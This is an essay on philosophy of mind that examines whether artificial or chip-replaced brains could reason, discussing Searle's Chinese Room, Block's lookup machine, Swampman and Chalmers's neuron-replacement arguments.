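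Godfrey-Smith conjectures that such rhythms, together with the connections between neurons, are central to experience. The rhythms might also matter for reasoning, since a person has to attend to an argument to work through it. But the experiment was about attention in flies, and other hardware might support attention without these rhythms. Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious artificial system might not have to be alive, although its hardware would have to be more like a nervous system than present computers are.

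### Caring

In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He argued that only a being that cares who it is can care about guilt, folly or death, and so really understand a story. This requirement is about caring, not experience or metabolism. If he is right, a machine that cares about nothing would not understand some premises and so could not reason from them.

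The idea that understanding requires caring about something is more plausible for some premises than for others. Someone who had never cared what anybody thought of her might well not understand why a character in a novel is ashamed. Understanding that the market is open on Tuesdays takes much less. Language models can now answer many questions about shame in novels, and nobody has shown that they care about anything. Caring is evidently not necessary for giving good answers, but it might still be necessary for understanding them.

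A broader version of the argument is that a reasoner must care whether its conclusions are right. This has some merit, because a person completely indifferent to mistakes would have no motive to check or correct her reasoning. But if caring means looking for errors and giving up a conclusion when a premise turns out to be false, an artificial brain could do it. If it means *feeling* concerned, the argument again depends on experience.

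It could also mean having something to lose, which Seth calls having "skin in the game". But a bacterium has something to lose and cannot reason, and a man who no longer cares whether he lives can still work out what day it is.

### From behaviourism to organicism

Pelczar ranks views about what a mind requires, from the most liberal to the most conservative. His example at the liberal end is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who told the *Washington Post* in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine said he could recognise a person by talking to it, whatever its brain was made of. Two days after the article appeared, Ned Block replied on Twitter that every system known to be sentient processes information through electrochemical signals, and that it would be foolish to assume this doesn't matter.

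The table applies the four views to two artificial brains that would both make a body behave like a person's. One copies a human brain neuron for neuron, and the other is wired quite differently.

| View | What a mind requires | Exact copy | Different wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | The right dispositions to behave | Mind | Mind |
| Input-output functionalism | The right dependence of outputs on inputs | Mind | Mind, if this dependence is the same |
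| Mainstream functionalism | The right organisation throughout | Mind | No mind, or doubtful |
| Organicism | The right biological processes | No mind | No mind |

Lemoine and Block were talking about sentience, whereas Pelczar's range covers minds in general. Someone could consistently be an organicist about experience and a functionalist about reasoning, and Pelczar also treats experience and reasoning differently. Block's remark therefore does not directly support the view that silicon cannot reason.

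### Enbrainment

Two computers can run the same program in very different ways, and this could matter even if being alive does not. In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Shiller (2026) uses *enbrainment* to mean the degree to which particular pieces of hardware carry out the main parts of a mind's processing. In a highly enbrained system, the same piece does the same job each time, doesn't do many very different jobs, and works for only one mind.

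Human brains are fairly enbrained. One region handles the edges and orientations of things a person sees, for example, and another specialises in faces, although some regions have many functions. Ordinary computers are not enbrained, because the same processor does one job after another and the system can move stored data from place to place. A data centre may even use different processors for different parts of a single reply from a language model.

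Enbrainment doesn't depend on living tissue. Shiller imagines a network that borrows the idle neurons of sleeping volunteers to run one central program. Its cells would be alive but not dedicated to it. A chip with a separate circuit for each task could be highly enbrained.

Shiller applies the idea to beliefs as well as experiences, so it bears directly on reasoning. It might help answer an objection to the theory that thinking is computation. The objection is that, with enough ingenuity, one can match the changing states of almost any complex object to the steps of a program. Searle claimed that the molecules in a wall could count as running the WordStar word processor. Requiring each part of the program to have its own physical part would exclude the wall. Some functionalists might also want the things that play mental roles to exist independently of those roles, as a brain region does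 and a variable in a program may not.

Shiller presents these as reasons to take enbrainment seriously, not as proof that minds need it. Reasoning probably doesn't need it. Two chess players can move their position to another board and continue the same game. Similarly, a computer may move a premise to another part of its memory between steps. If changing the premise would still change the conclusion, the two are still connected. The wall has no such connection, which is enough to exclude it.

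### A replaced brain and a built brain

Suppose engineers have replaced each of a woman's neurons with its own chip and left the rest of her body unchanged. Her brain still regulates a living body that can go hungry and die. She may still have experiences if they depend on regulating such a body, but not if they depend on neurons that maintain themselves. Seth draws on both ideas, so it is unclear what he should conclude about her. Godfrey-Smith's answer would depend largely on whether the chips reproduced the brain's large-scale rhythms. Haugeland's point about caring gives no reason to think she has changed, since she has as much at stake as before.

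If she still has experiences, neither claim gives a reason to deny that she reasons. If she has lost them, Searle would have to say that none of her states are thoughts. Pelczar would say that she has the same beliefs as before, provided the chips preserve the right input-output properties. Her brain would also be highly enbrained, unlike the one in Lanier's version, which ends up entirely as software.

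A built brain without a body has no heartbeat to regulate and no metabolism. Horgan and Tienson would not count the missing body against it, because they think that a brain in a vat could have all the experiences of an ordinary person. Seth would deny that it was conscious unless it was in some sense alive. To conclude that it cannot reason, one has to combine the two claims:

1. Reasoning requires thoughts that are about something.
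2. Only a being with experiences can have such thoughts.
3. Only living things have experiences.
4. This brain is not alive.
5. So this brain cannot reason.

The argument is valid, but the second and third premises come from different theories. Horgan and Tienson's case for phenomenal intentionality doesn't require the thinker to be alive, and Seth's case for biological naturalism doesn't require thought to depend on experience. If these two premises are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is only 25%.

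The fourth premise might also fail. Engineers could try to build a brain that found its own energy and continually replaced its own parts. If such a brain counted as alive, the argument would not apply to it, even if it contained no ordinary living cells.

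## Thought experiments about machines that only behave as if they understand

Even if an artificial brain doesn't need to be alive, its builders have to know what to copy from a living one. By the late 1970s, some researchers thought the right program would be enough, because they believed the mind relates to the brain as a program relates to the computer that runs it. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this view "strong AI" and argued it was false. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats programs only as tools for studying the mind.

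### The Chinese Room

His example was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Most people would say he didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script" of what normally happens in restaurants. It therefore seemed to reason as well as to understand.

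Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines doing such a program's work by hand. Someone locks him in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are a script, a story, and a list of questions, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

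The people outside also give him stories in English with questions about them, and he answers these just as well. He understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either.

The man in the room does reason. He may think, "This shape matches rule 40, so I have to hand back that shape." But he doesn't infer that the hamburger went uneaten, because he doesn't know the symbols are about a hamburger. Unless something else in the room has thoughts about the hamburger, the reasoning behind the Chinese answer is only apparent.

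### The formal version

Searle's *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, an article from 1990, reduces the argument to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are purely formal, or *syntactic*. They specify what to do with symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents, or *semantics*. Their thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
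4. So no program is enough by itself for a mind.

Searle uses the Chinese Room to support the third premise. He also imagines that the man in the room starts treating the symbols as chess moves, while a woman watching through the window treats them as stock market predictions. Nothing in the symbols themselves makes them Chinese sentences rather than chess moves or stock market predictions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a parody of that argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. In the parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The mistake is to confuse a recipe with what happens when somebody follows it. Similarly, a program on a shelf can't add two numbers, but a computer running it is a physical system whose parts affect one another.

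Searle had already answered a similar point by saying that anyone who appeals to the physical properties of the hardware has given up strong AI, which holds that the hardware doesn't matter. This doesn't follow, because a defender of strong AI can say that the hardware matters only because its parts must affect one another as the program specifies. But the parody doesn't refute Searle either. Thought might need particular materials, just as the recipe won't produce a cake if the cook uses sand instead of flour.

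### The systems reply

The most common objection is that the whole room may understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. He is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the symbols and his scratch paper. Similarly, a single neuron doesn't understand Chinese, but it can be part of a brain that does.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle adds that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, it would be hard to deny that stomachs understand, since one can describe a stomach as processing information too.

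The answer about memorising assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of him does. *The Chinese Room Argument* discusses two critics, among others, whose examples challenge this. Jack Copeland points out that when people catch a cricket ball, parts of their brains solve equations that most of them couldn't solve themselves. Cole imagines asking the room in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies won't describe the man's height or his breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is somebody other than the man, so his failure to understand them doesn't show that nobody does.

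Haugeland compared the man who has memorised the rules to a patient with two personalities. One speaks English, and the other, whom he called Hao, reads and writes only Chinese. Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues, in *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room*, reply that if someone tells the man a joke in Chinese, he may give the right response but won't get the joke or feel amused. This is true of the man, but Haugeland was asking about Hao. However, Haugeland hasn't shown that Hao exists. The systems reply exposes a gap in the argument, but it gives little reason to think that the room understands.

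### The robot and brain simulator replies

Some critics agree that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but think that a computer in a robot might. If the robot had a camera, arms and legs, its symbol for a hamburger could be connected to actual hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. He has more symbols to match and still doesn't know what they mean.

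Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world, but that it doesn't follow that every link would be wrong. This seems right, since a person can know what a hamburger is without anyone inside his head knowing which signals come from his eyes. But as Searle notes, anyone who makes the robot reply already concedes that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols.

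In the brain simulator reply, a program copies the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as she understands a story. Supporters of the reply argue that if she understands the story, the machine must too. Searle imagines that the man now operates a huge system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, the junction between two neurons. When Chinese symbols arrive, he looks up which valves to turn. After all the right "firings", the Chinese answer comes out at the other end.

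Searle thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The pipes copy the pattern of the firings, but he says they lack what matters about the brain, its ability to produce thoughts.

*The Chinese Room Argument* points out that this example depends on a different intuition. In the original room, Searle could say from his own point of view that he understood nothing. In this example the man only turns valves, so his ignorance is irrelevant, and the example relies on readers judging directly that plumbing can't understand. Leibniz relied on a similar judgement about his mill. Ray Kurzweil objected that one could argue in the same way that brains don't understand, since they work by changing concentrations of chemicals that mean nothing in themselves.

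Paul and Patricia Churchland also distrust the intuition. They imagine someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. He would be wrong because, as Steven Pinker explains, the magnet moves too slowly to produce visible waves. Searle answers that physicists can explain how electromagnetic waves constitute light, whereas symbols have no physical powers that could produce meaning. He is right that nobody has explained how a pattern of activity could amount to understanding. But he also admits that science is largely ignorant of how neurons produce mental states, so the lack of an explanation is a poor reason to think that neurons can produce understanding and pipes can't.

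### The causal powers of the brain

Searle holds that a machine could think, because brains are machines and brains think. In 1990 he added the premise that brains cause minds, and concluded that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's. He compares such a thing to an electric engine, which must have at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, but doesn't have to burn petrol.

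It follows that an artificial brain could think if it duplicated the relevant powers, which it couldn't do just by running a program. It wouldn't necessarily need neurons. In 1980 Searle wrote that Martians might have thoughts even if their brains were made of different stuff. He called this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis is possible with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's. In 1990 he said that, for all we know, someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes.

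His argument is therefore directed at the program, not the material. He does think the material matters, and in 1980 he called stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes the wrong kind of stuff for thought. However, the Chinese Room doesn't support that claim. At most, it shows that running a program would not be enough to make the pipes think. He never says which powers the pipes lack, so nobody can test whether a chip has them.

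If each chip in a replaced brain does the physical work of one neuron, the chips may have the powers that Searle has in mind, and he has no argument that they don't. In Lanier's software version, Searle would say that the computer only simulates thinking.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle often says that simulation is not duplication. A simulation of digestion, for example, can't digest a pizza. He applies the point to thinking about arithmetic as much as to feeling anxious.

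As Seth's contrast between rain and chess suggests, the slogan is true only of some things. Suppose a meteorologist simulates a storm that drops 68 millimetres of rain on Monday and 57 on Tuesday. No rain falls, but the two figures really do add up to 125. Similarly, if a program simulating a mathematician prints a proof that there is no largest prime number, readers can check the proof, and it is as good as one written by hand.

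To separate these cases, Chalmers proposed that a simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing depends only on how a system's parts are organised. A storm fails this test because it needs water, while chess seems to pass, since people can play it with wooden pieces or by post. *The Chinese Room Argument* adds the example of artificial hearts, which one could regard as real hearts made from different materials. A computer model of a heart pumps no blood, but an artificial heart does. An artificial brain that controlled a body would be like the artificial heart in one respect, because it would really move the arms and legs.

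But reasoning is more than its results. The printed proof is a real proof whatever produced it, just as the ferry machine's "No" is the right answer. What matters is whether the simulated mathematician *inferred* that there is no largest prime. There are at least three possibilities:

- Perhaps to infer something is only for states that represent the premises to produce a state that represents the conclusion, in a way that depends on how they are related. If so, a detailed enough simulation would contain this process, and reasoning belongs with the sum.
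- Perhaps those states must also be about numbers without help from an interpreter. Then it depends on what gives a state its content, which might include things outside the computer.
- Perhaps inference requires experience, and experience depends on the chemistry of living cells. If so, reasoning belongs with the storm.

Nobody can use the slogan to choose between these, because one has to choose between them before knowing whether the slogan applies to reasoning.

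### Where content comes from

Several theories try to explain how a physical state could be about something without anyone interpreting it. On *causal* theories, a state in someone's head is about kiwis if it has the right causal connection with them, for example if kiwis tend to trigger it. These theories have trouble explaining mistakes. If a hen at dusk also triggers the state, one could say that the state is about both kiwis and hens at dusk, in which case the person didn't mistake the hen for a kiwi.

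On *evolutionary* theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, a state is about kiwis if its function is to track them, and it has that function because tracking them helped the animal's ancestors survive. Just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood when it fails to do so, a state with the function of tracking kiwis can respond to a hen by mistake. Fred Dretske allowed that learning, as well as natural selection, can give states genuine content. The dog that eats a meat substitute shows that such histories may not settle some fine distinctions in content.

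On *inferential role* theories, a state gets its content from its connections with other states. A state is about kiwis partly because it leads to the thought that something is a bird and cannot fly. These theories fit reasoning well, since someone who drew no conclusions from "That's a kiwi" would hardly have understood it. But the soft-drink machine in Panama kept all its internal connections while its states came to stand for a different coin. Connections inside a system don't seem to fully determine content, and some philosophers combine them with connections to the outside world.

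None of these theories requires neurons. According to *The Chinese Room Argument*, a state of a brain, a computer or even a hydraulic system could represent kiwis. If so, Searle's water pipes could also represent things, given suitable connections or a suitable history. Searle doesn't accept these theories, because he ties meaning to consciousness.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson described a case that depends on a being's history rather than its material. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends in English and seems to go on writing his articles. Davidson denied that Swampman recognises the friends, because it has never met them, or that it means anything by its words, because it never learned them.

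| Theory | Why a state is about kiwis | Whether Swampman can think about kiwis on his first day |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | It has the right causal connection with kiwis | Only if the connection needs no past contact with kiwis |
| Evolutionary | Selection or learning gave it the job of tracking kiwis | No |
| Inferential role | It has the right connections with other states | Yes |

Swampman's neurons are just like Davidson's, so if he has no thoughts, it is because of his history and not what his brain is made of. Dretske said much the same about most machines. He compared their states to counterfeit money, which may be a perfect copy of real money but has the wrong origin.

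An artificial brain switched on with a full set of ready-made "memories" is in a similar position. But if Dretske is right, it could acquire real thoughts by learning, and after some years of dealing with ferries and timetables it might reason about them as well as anyone. A brain whose neurons are replaced with chips starts with an advantage, because each chip takes over a neuron's job in a brain that already has a history. A brain copied from a scan of a person is harder to classify, because it has never met the person's friends but its resemblance to the original is not accidental.

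Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman doesn't reason. If a traveller handed him a timetable, he would compare the times and say that the last ferry had gone, following the same steps as Davidson would. Defenders of the historical theories can reply that he would soon learn enough to have thoughts. But they still have to say that on his first day he only appears to reason, although every process in his brain is the same as in a man who does reason.

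### Block's lookup machine

Searle's rule book could contain a program that works out its answers step by step, but Block's imaginary machine does not work out its answers this way. Block used it to criticise the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He notes that people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist, mainly by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

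Block therefore considers a definition that doesn't depend on a judge. It defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like having thought or reason, not being clever. His lookup machine is a counterexample to defining intelligence as this capacity.

As McDermott (2013) explains in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the machine's programmers store every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After each later remark, it finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and again prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

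Nobody could build the machine. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰ possible remarks of 100 characters, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴³. If the judge makes two such remarks, there are about 2 × 10²⁸⁶ possible pairs. By comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The table's size doesn't affect Block's conclusion, because he claims only that such a machine is conceivable. But a real artificial brain that could answer whatever people asked it for an hour couldn't be using a complete table, because the table would be too large. The brain would have to work out at least some of its replies, though not necessarily by reasoning.

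McDermott objects that the table need not be trivial. Suppose that someone wrote a program that modelled a human mind, and another program converted it into a table to make it run faster. He argues that anyone who would credit the original program with mental states should also credit the table with them, since the table is only an optimised version of that program. On this view, it is a mistake to consider only the simple process that searches the table and ignore the table itself.

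He is right that the table could contain the results of a great deal of intelligence. But a schoolboy who reads "56" from a multiplication table hasn't multiplied seven by eight, even if a brilliant mathematician compiled the table. A reasoner, unlike the lookup machine, can change many answers by changing one belief. If the ferry clerk learns that the last ferry now leaves at eight, she will change her answers to many different questions. The lookup machine has no single record of the time of the last ferry, so an engineer would have to correct each of its replies separately.

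Block accepts that a being could reason without working as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like humans but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. But his argument would count equally against a lookup machine made of living cells.

### Robots run by living neurons

Engineers can also put living neurons into a machine. Nasuto and colleagues describe a small wheeled robot at the University of Reading whose "brain" was a culture of thousands of neurons from the cortex of foetal rats, grown on a grid of electrodes. Preparing the tissue had destroyed the connections between the cells, but new ones soon formed, and the culture matured in about a month. Its activity then drove the robot's wheels, and the robot's sensors sent signals back to the neurons as brief electrical pulses. The robot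 could steer around simple obstacles.

Nasuto and colleagues argue that if the Chinese Room argument is sound, the robot doesn't understand that it is facing a wall. They say the experimenters impose the arrangement that turns the cultured neurons' activity into steering, so any meaning in it belongs to the experimenters. The robot also lacks a body that the neurons have to keep alive.

They say the same about rats that experimenters steer by remote control. In one experiment, an implant stimulated areas of a rat's brain that handle touch and reward, and after several days of training the rat followed commands. The rat has a complete living body, but the commanded movements don't arise from its own needs. Nasuto and colleagues compare the rat to people with alien hand syndrome, who see one of their arms act without their control and don't know why.

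This conclusion doesn't follow from Searle's argument alone. He argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding, but a culture of neurons also has at least some of the brain's biochemistry. Nasuto and colleagues therefore rely on a further theory, that understanding depends on a brain and body that regulate themselves while dealing with the world. People who reject that theory may still doubt that the robot understands anything, because a very simple machine with no neurons can also avoid obstacles. Nasuto and colleagues limit their claim to the hybrids engineers currently build.

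If they are right about the robot, living neurons are not enough for understanding. The remote-controlled rat is different because it resembles a person with an answer implant. It has a working brain, but the device makes it move without giving it a reason to. Nasuto and colleagues also mention an implant that took over from a rat's hippocampus during a test of spatial memory. The rat failed the test when the device was off and passed when it was back on. Their complaint about foreign commands is much less convincing here, because this device restored an ability without directing where the rat went.

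## Thought experiments that replace the brain part by part

The implant that restored the rat's spatial memory did the work of one small part of a living brain. Philosophers have asked what would happen if surgeons kept replacing parts until no living tissue remained. Each replacement changes very little, so anyone who thinks the resulting artificial brain cannot reason has to explain how the person lost the ability.

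*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) describes a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons with silicon chips, starting with a single neuron. Tiny transducers convert the electrical and chemical signals reaching the chip into digital form, and convert its output back. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, a digital connection can join the chips, so transducers are needed only at the border with the remaining tissue. That border moves outwards until chips have replaced every neuron, along with any other cells that contribute to the brain's work. The brain stays connected to the body throughout.

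Chalmers stipulates that each chip does exactly what the neuron it replaced did. The brain at every stage is then a *functional isomorph* of the original, meaning its parts have the same causal organisation down to a stated level of detail, here the single neuron. The two brains must also be in corresponding states, because a person's sleeping twin might share her organisation but would not share her experiences.

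### Pylyshyn's version and Searle's three outcomes

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used the procedure in 1980, in a commentary on Searle's Chinese Room paper. Searle held that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's. Pylyshyn took this to imply that two systems could work in the same way, part for part, while only one of them meant anything. If so, a person whose neurons were gradually replaced by chips would probably keep talking as before, but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it", because her words would have become just noises that circuits caused her to make.

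Pylyshyn found this consequence astonishing and thought it counted against Searle. He also asked which level of the brain has the special powers. Whether Searle chose groups of cells, single neurons or protein molecules, someone could simulate that level in another material. Searle would give his usual answer that a simulation is not a duplicate. Pylyshyn added that the man in the Chinese Room is made of the right material and still doesn't understand Chinese. This point is weaker, because Searle can say the right material is necessary for understanding without saying it is enough.

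Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, tells the story from the patient's point of view. She is going blind, and her doctors put chips into her visual cortex, which restore her sight. Her brain continues to deteriorate and they continue to add chips, until she can hear them rattle when she shakes her head. Searle describes three possible outcomes:

- Her mental life goes on exactly as before.
- Her experience shrinks to nothing while her behaviour stays the same. When the doctors hold up a red object, she wants to cry out that she is blind, but she hears her own voice say that she sees it.
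- Her mental life stays the same while she slowly becomes paralysed. The doctors decide that she is brain dead, and she cannot tell them that they are wrong.

Searle uses these outcomes to argue that either consciousness or the behaviour normally associated with it can exist without the other. The third has a real-life parallel in Guillain-Barré syndrome, which he says can leave patients completely paralysed but fully conscious. He accepts that the first is conceivable but calls it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. In 1990 he had been more open to the possibility that a machine made of silicon chips could think.

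In the second outcome, the patient can still reason at first. She hears herself speak, compares the words with what she meant to say, and concludes that she has lost control of her speech. Chalmers replies that this could not happen to a functional isomorph. Her new belief that she is blind would have to correspond to something in her brain, but her remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done if she could see. It would be very strange if the belief corresponded to something in the chips instead. The third outcome, in which she is paralysed, also fails as a counterexample, because the chips have not reproduced the neurons' function.

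### Fading and dancing qualia

*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers argues that a functional isomorph of a conscious person would have the same qualia as that person. His *fading qualia* argument begins by supposing the opposite:

1. A functional isomorph of a conscious person could have no experience at all, because it is made of silicon.
2. If so, a series of small replacements leads from the person to this isomorph, and every stage in between is also an isomorph.
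3. Somewhere in the series, experience either stops suddenly or fades.
4. If it stops suddenly, exchanging one neuron, or even a few molecules, could switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature has a break like this.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series is conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything she experiences.
6. Both results are very implausible, so the supposition is probably false.

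Chalmers illustrates the fifth step with Joe, who is halfway through the series and watching basketball. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache, but he experiences only tepid pink, murky brown and a faint twinge. When experience fades in ordinary life, such as when people fall asleep, their abilities fade too. Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see, but Chalmers says their capacity to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe's works perfectly.

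The *dancing qualia* argument is meant to show that the isomorph would also have the same kind of experiences as the original person. Suppose the isomorph sees blue where the original person sees red. Chalmers divides the replacement into ten stages. Ten steps that were each too small to notice could not add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably. The surgeons take the silicon circuit responsible for that difference and install it in the person's head beside the neurons that do the same job, with a switch between the two.

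Each time they flip the switch, the apple on her desk switches between looking red and looking blue to her. She carries on as if nothing had happened, because her brain's organisation is the same in both positions. Chalmers thinks it extremely implausible that a rational person who was paying attention could miss such a change. He keeps the circuit small because replacing half a brain at once might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare.

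Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find it absurd that a person could fail to notice a real change in experience. If the signals from the back of the brain to the front stay exactly the same, the person might well miss the change when introspecting. A reader replied that Chalmers calls such a failure only implausible, not contradictory. That is a fair reading of Chalmers, but Schwitzgebel's point also makes the failure less implausible. When people notice that a colour has changed, the change has normally affected the signals their judgement depends on, but the switch in the thought experiment leaves those signals unchanged.

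### A version about reasoning

Pylyshyn's version is about meaning and Chalmers's arguments are about experience. In a version about reasoning, the patient could be the ferry clerk, who compares the time of the last sailing with the clock and tells the traveller that he cannot cross tonight.

If reasoning is a matter of causal organisation, at the level of neurons or any coarser level, the clerk can by definition still reason afterwards, because the procedure preserves that organisation. This argument assumes functionalism, so it cannot be evidence for it.

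If reasoning needs something more, such as experience or the chemistry of living cells, the clerk might at some stage stop reasoning and only appear to reason. A sudden loss is implausible for the reason Chalmers gives. A gradual loss is hard to describe, because at every stage she responds to her premises as well as she ever did. She would still change her answer if the timetable changed or if she found that she had misread the clock. Sam, who would have believed on almost any evidence that Real Madrid lost, fails this test.

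She could not notice the loss either, and would go on thinking that she reasoned. To notice it, she would have to form a new belief, but Chalmers's reply to Searle applies again, because nothing in her brain would correspond to that belief.

Chalmers argues that fading is implausible because a person who is rational throughout would have to make a mistake of this kind. Here we cannot assume that the half-replaced clerk is still rational, because that is the question in dispute. If she has partly lost the ability to reason, it is not surprising that she is wrong about herself. Chalmers himself says that "anything goes" when a person's belief-forming mechanisms are impaired. He could reply that the clerk makes no unusually poor inferences. The sceptic will answer that she makes fewer and fewer inferences of any kind, and that the chips merely produce the conclusions that inference would have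 produced.

This also reveals a gap in the fading qualia argument. Someone who believes that reasoning depends on experience can say that the two fade together, so no one in the middle of the series is fully rational but wrong about her experience. The dancing qualia argument is less vulnerable, because the switched circuit might affect only the subject's experience of colour. She would still reason with her own neurons and have plenty of other experiences.

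A similar switch can test reasoning. Suppose the surgeons attach it only to the small circuit that takes the clerk from the two times to the conclusion that the traveller cannot cross, and leave the rest of her brain alone. In one position her neurons carry out this step, and in the other a chip does. The sceptic has to agree that she is otherwise a normal reasoner. She can go over the step again, write it down and compare it with the timetable, and she will find nothing wrong. The sceptic must then say that the switch turned her inference into an imitation of one, even though she could not discover this by thinking carefully.

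Failing to notice a lost inference is less absurd than failing to see an apple turn blue, because people are often wrong about how they reached a conclusion. The man in the post office who judges that the clerk is kind cannot say why he thinks so. Not noticing a loss is therefore only weak evidence that nothing was lost. A better reason to doubt the sceptic is that the supposed loss would not affect which conclusions the clerk drew, which ones she gave up, or how well she checked them. Someone who says that the chip's material matters needs to explain what else it contributes to reasoning.

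Searle has such an account for a brain with no experiences at all, because he thinks its states would not be thoughts. The account doesn't help him much when the clerk has only a single chip, because she is still conscious of her premises and conclusion. The sceptic's case is therefore much stronger at the end of the series than at the beginning.

### Whether a chip could do a neuron's work

Some philosophers doubt that the series of replacements could begin. Rosa Cao argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) that the functions of real neurons severely limit what could replace them. Neurons do more than send all-or-nothing electrical pulses. The brain also signals with nitric oxide, a gas that spreads to cells without passing through a synapse. Cells called astrocytes help to regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including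 startle responses. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them, so a battery-powered chip would need another way to reproduce that signalling.

A neuron also changes as it works, so a perfect replacement would need to match both its next signal and every later change in how it responded to other signals. The replacement would also have to work as fast as the neuron. Cao notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. Godfrey-Smith's conjecture about large-scale electrical rhythms raises a related difficulty, because chips that passed on only the pulses might not produce those rhythms.

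Chalmers answers that if silicon cannot do a neuron's work, no silicon isomorph is possible, and his principle about isomorphs is unaffected. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle allows for laws of nature under which only systems of neurons, glia and similar cells could have the organisation that consciousness requires. But this reply makes the principle less useful, because someone who asks whether a person with an artificial brain could reason wants to know about devices that could exist.

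It is also unclear how much of this chemistry is necessary for reasoning. Caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, one of the signalling molecules Cao mentions, but the clerk can still work out after a cup of coffee that the ferry has gone. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao quotes, compares the important patterns in the nervous system to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air inside it changes. If reasoning depends on such large-scale patterns, a device might preserve reasoning without copying every molecule. But the resulting brain would not be an exact isomorph at the level of neurons, so someone would have to test whether it behaved as before.

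Cao mainly doubts that all of a brain's functions could be reproduced together. She is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, so her argument counts more against a replaced brain than against a repair implant. She also rejects a quick argument that problem solving must be possible in many materials because an answer is the same whether a person speaks it or a screen displays it. In her view, this confuses the output of a process with the process itself.

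### Gradual change and vague limits

Removing one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Small steps can therefore lead from a clear case to a clear non-case even if no single step makes the difference. Reasoning may have vague limits too, since children presumably don't start to reason on a particular day. A sceptic can therefore say that the clerk no longer reasons at the end of the series, even if the sceptic can't name the neuron whose removal made the difference.

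Chalmers denies that his argument has this weakness. He accepts that there may be a continuum, and objects only to what the middle of it would be like. His objection works well if Joe's experience is faint, because Joe is then definitely wrong to call it bright. It works less well if Joe is a borderline case of having any experience at all, because there might then be no fact about his experience for him to be wrong about.

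The comparison with heaps does not help the sceptic show that anything was lost. A heap shrinks as grains are removed, and its size is part of what makes it a heap. The clerk has fewer neurons after each operation, but the artificial parts still do everything the lost neurons did to connect her premises with her conclusions. The sceptic still has to explain why reasoning should depend on the number of living neurons as a heap depends on the number of grains.

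### Reports and the chip test

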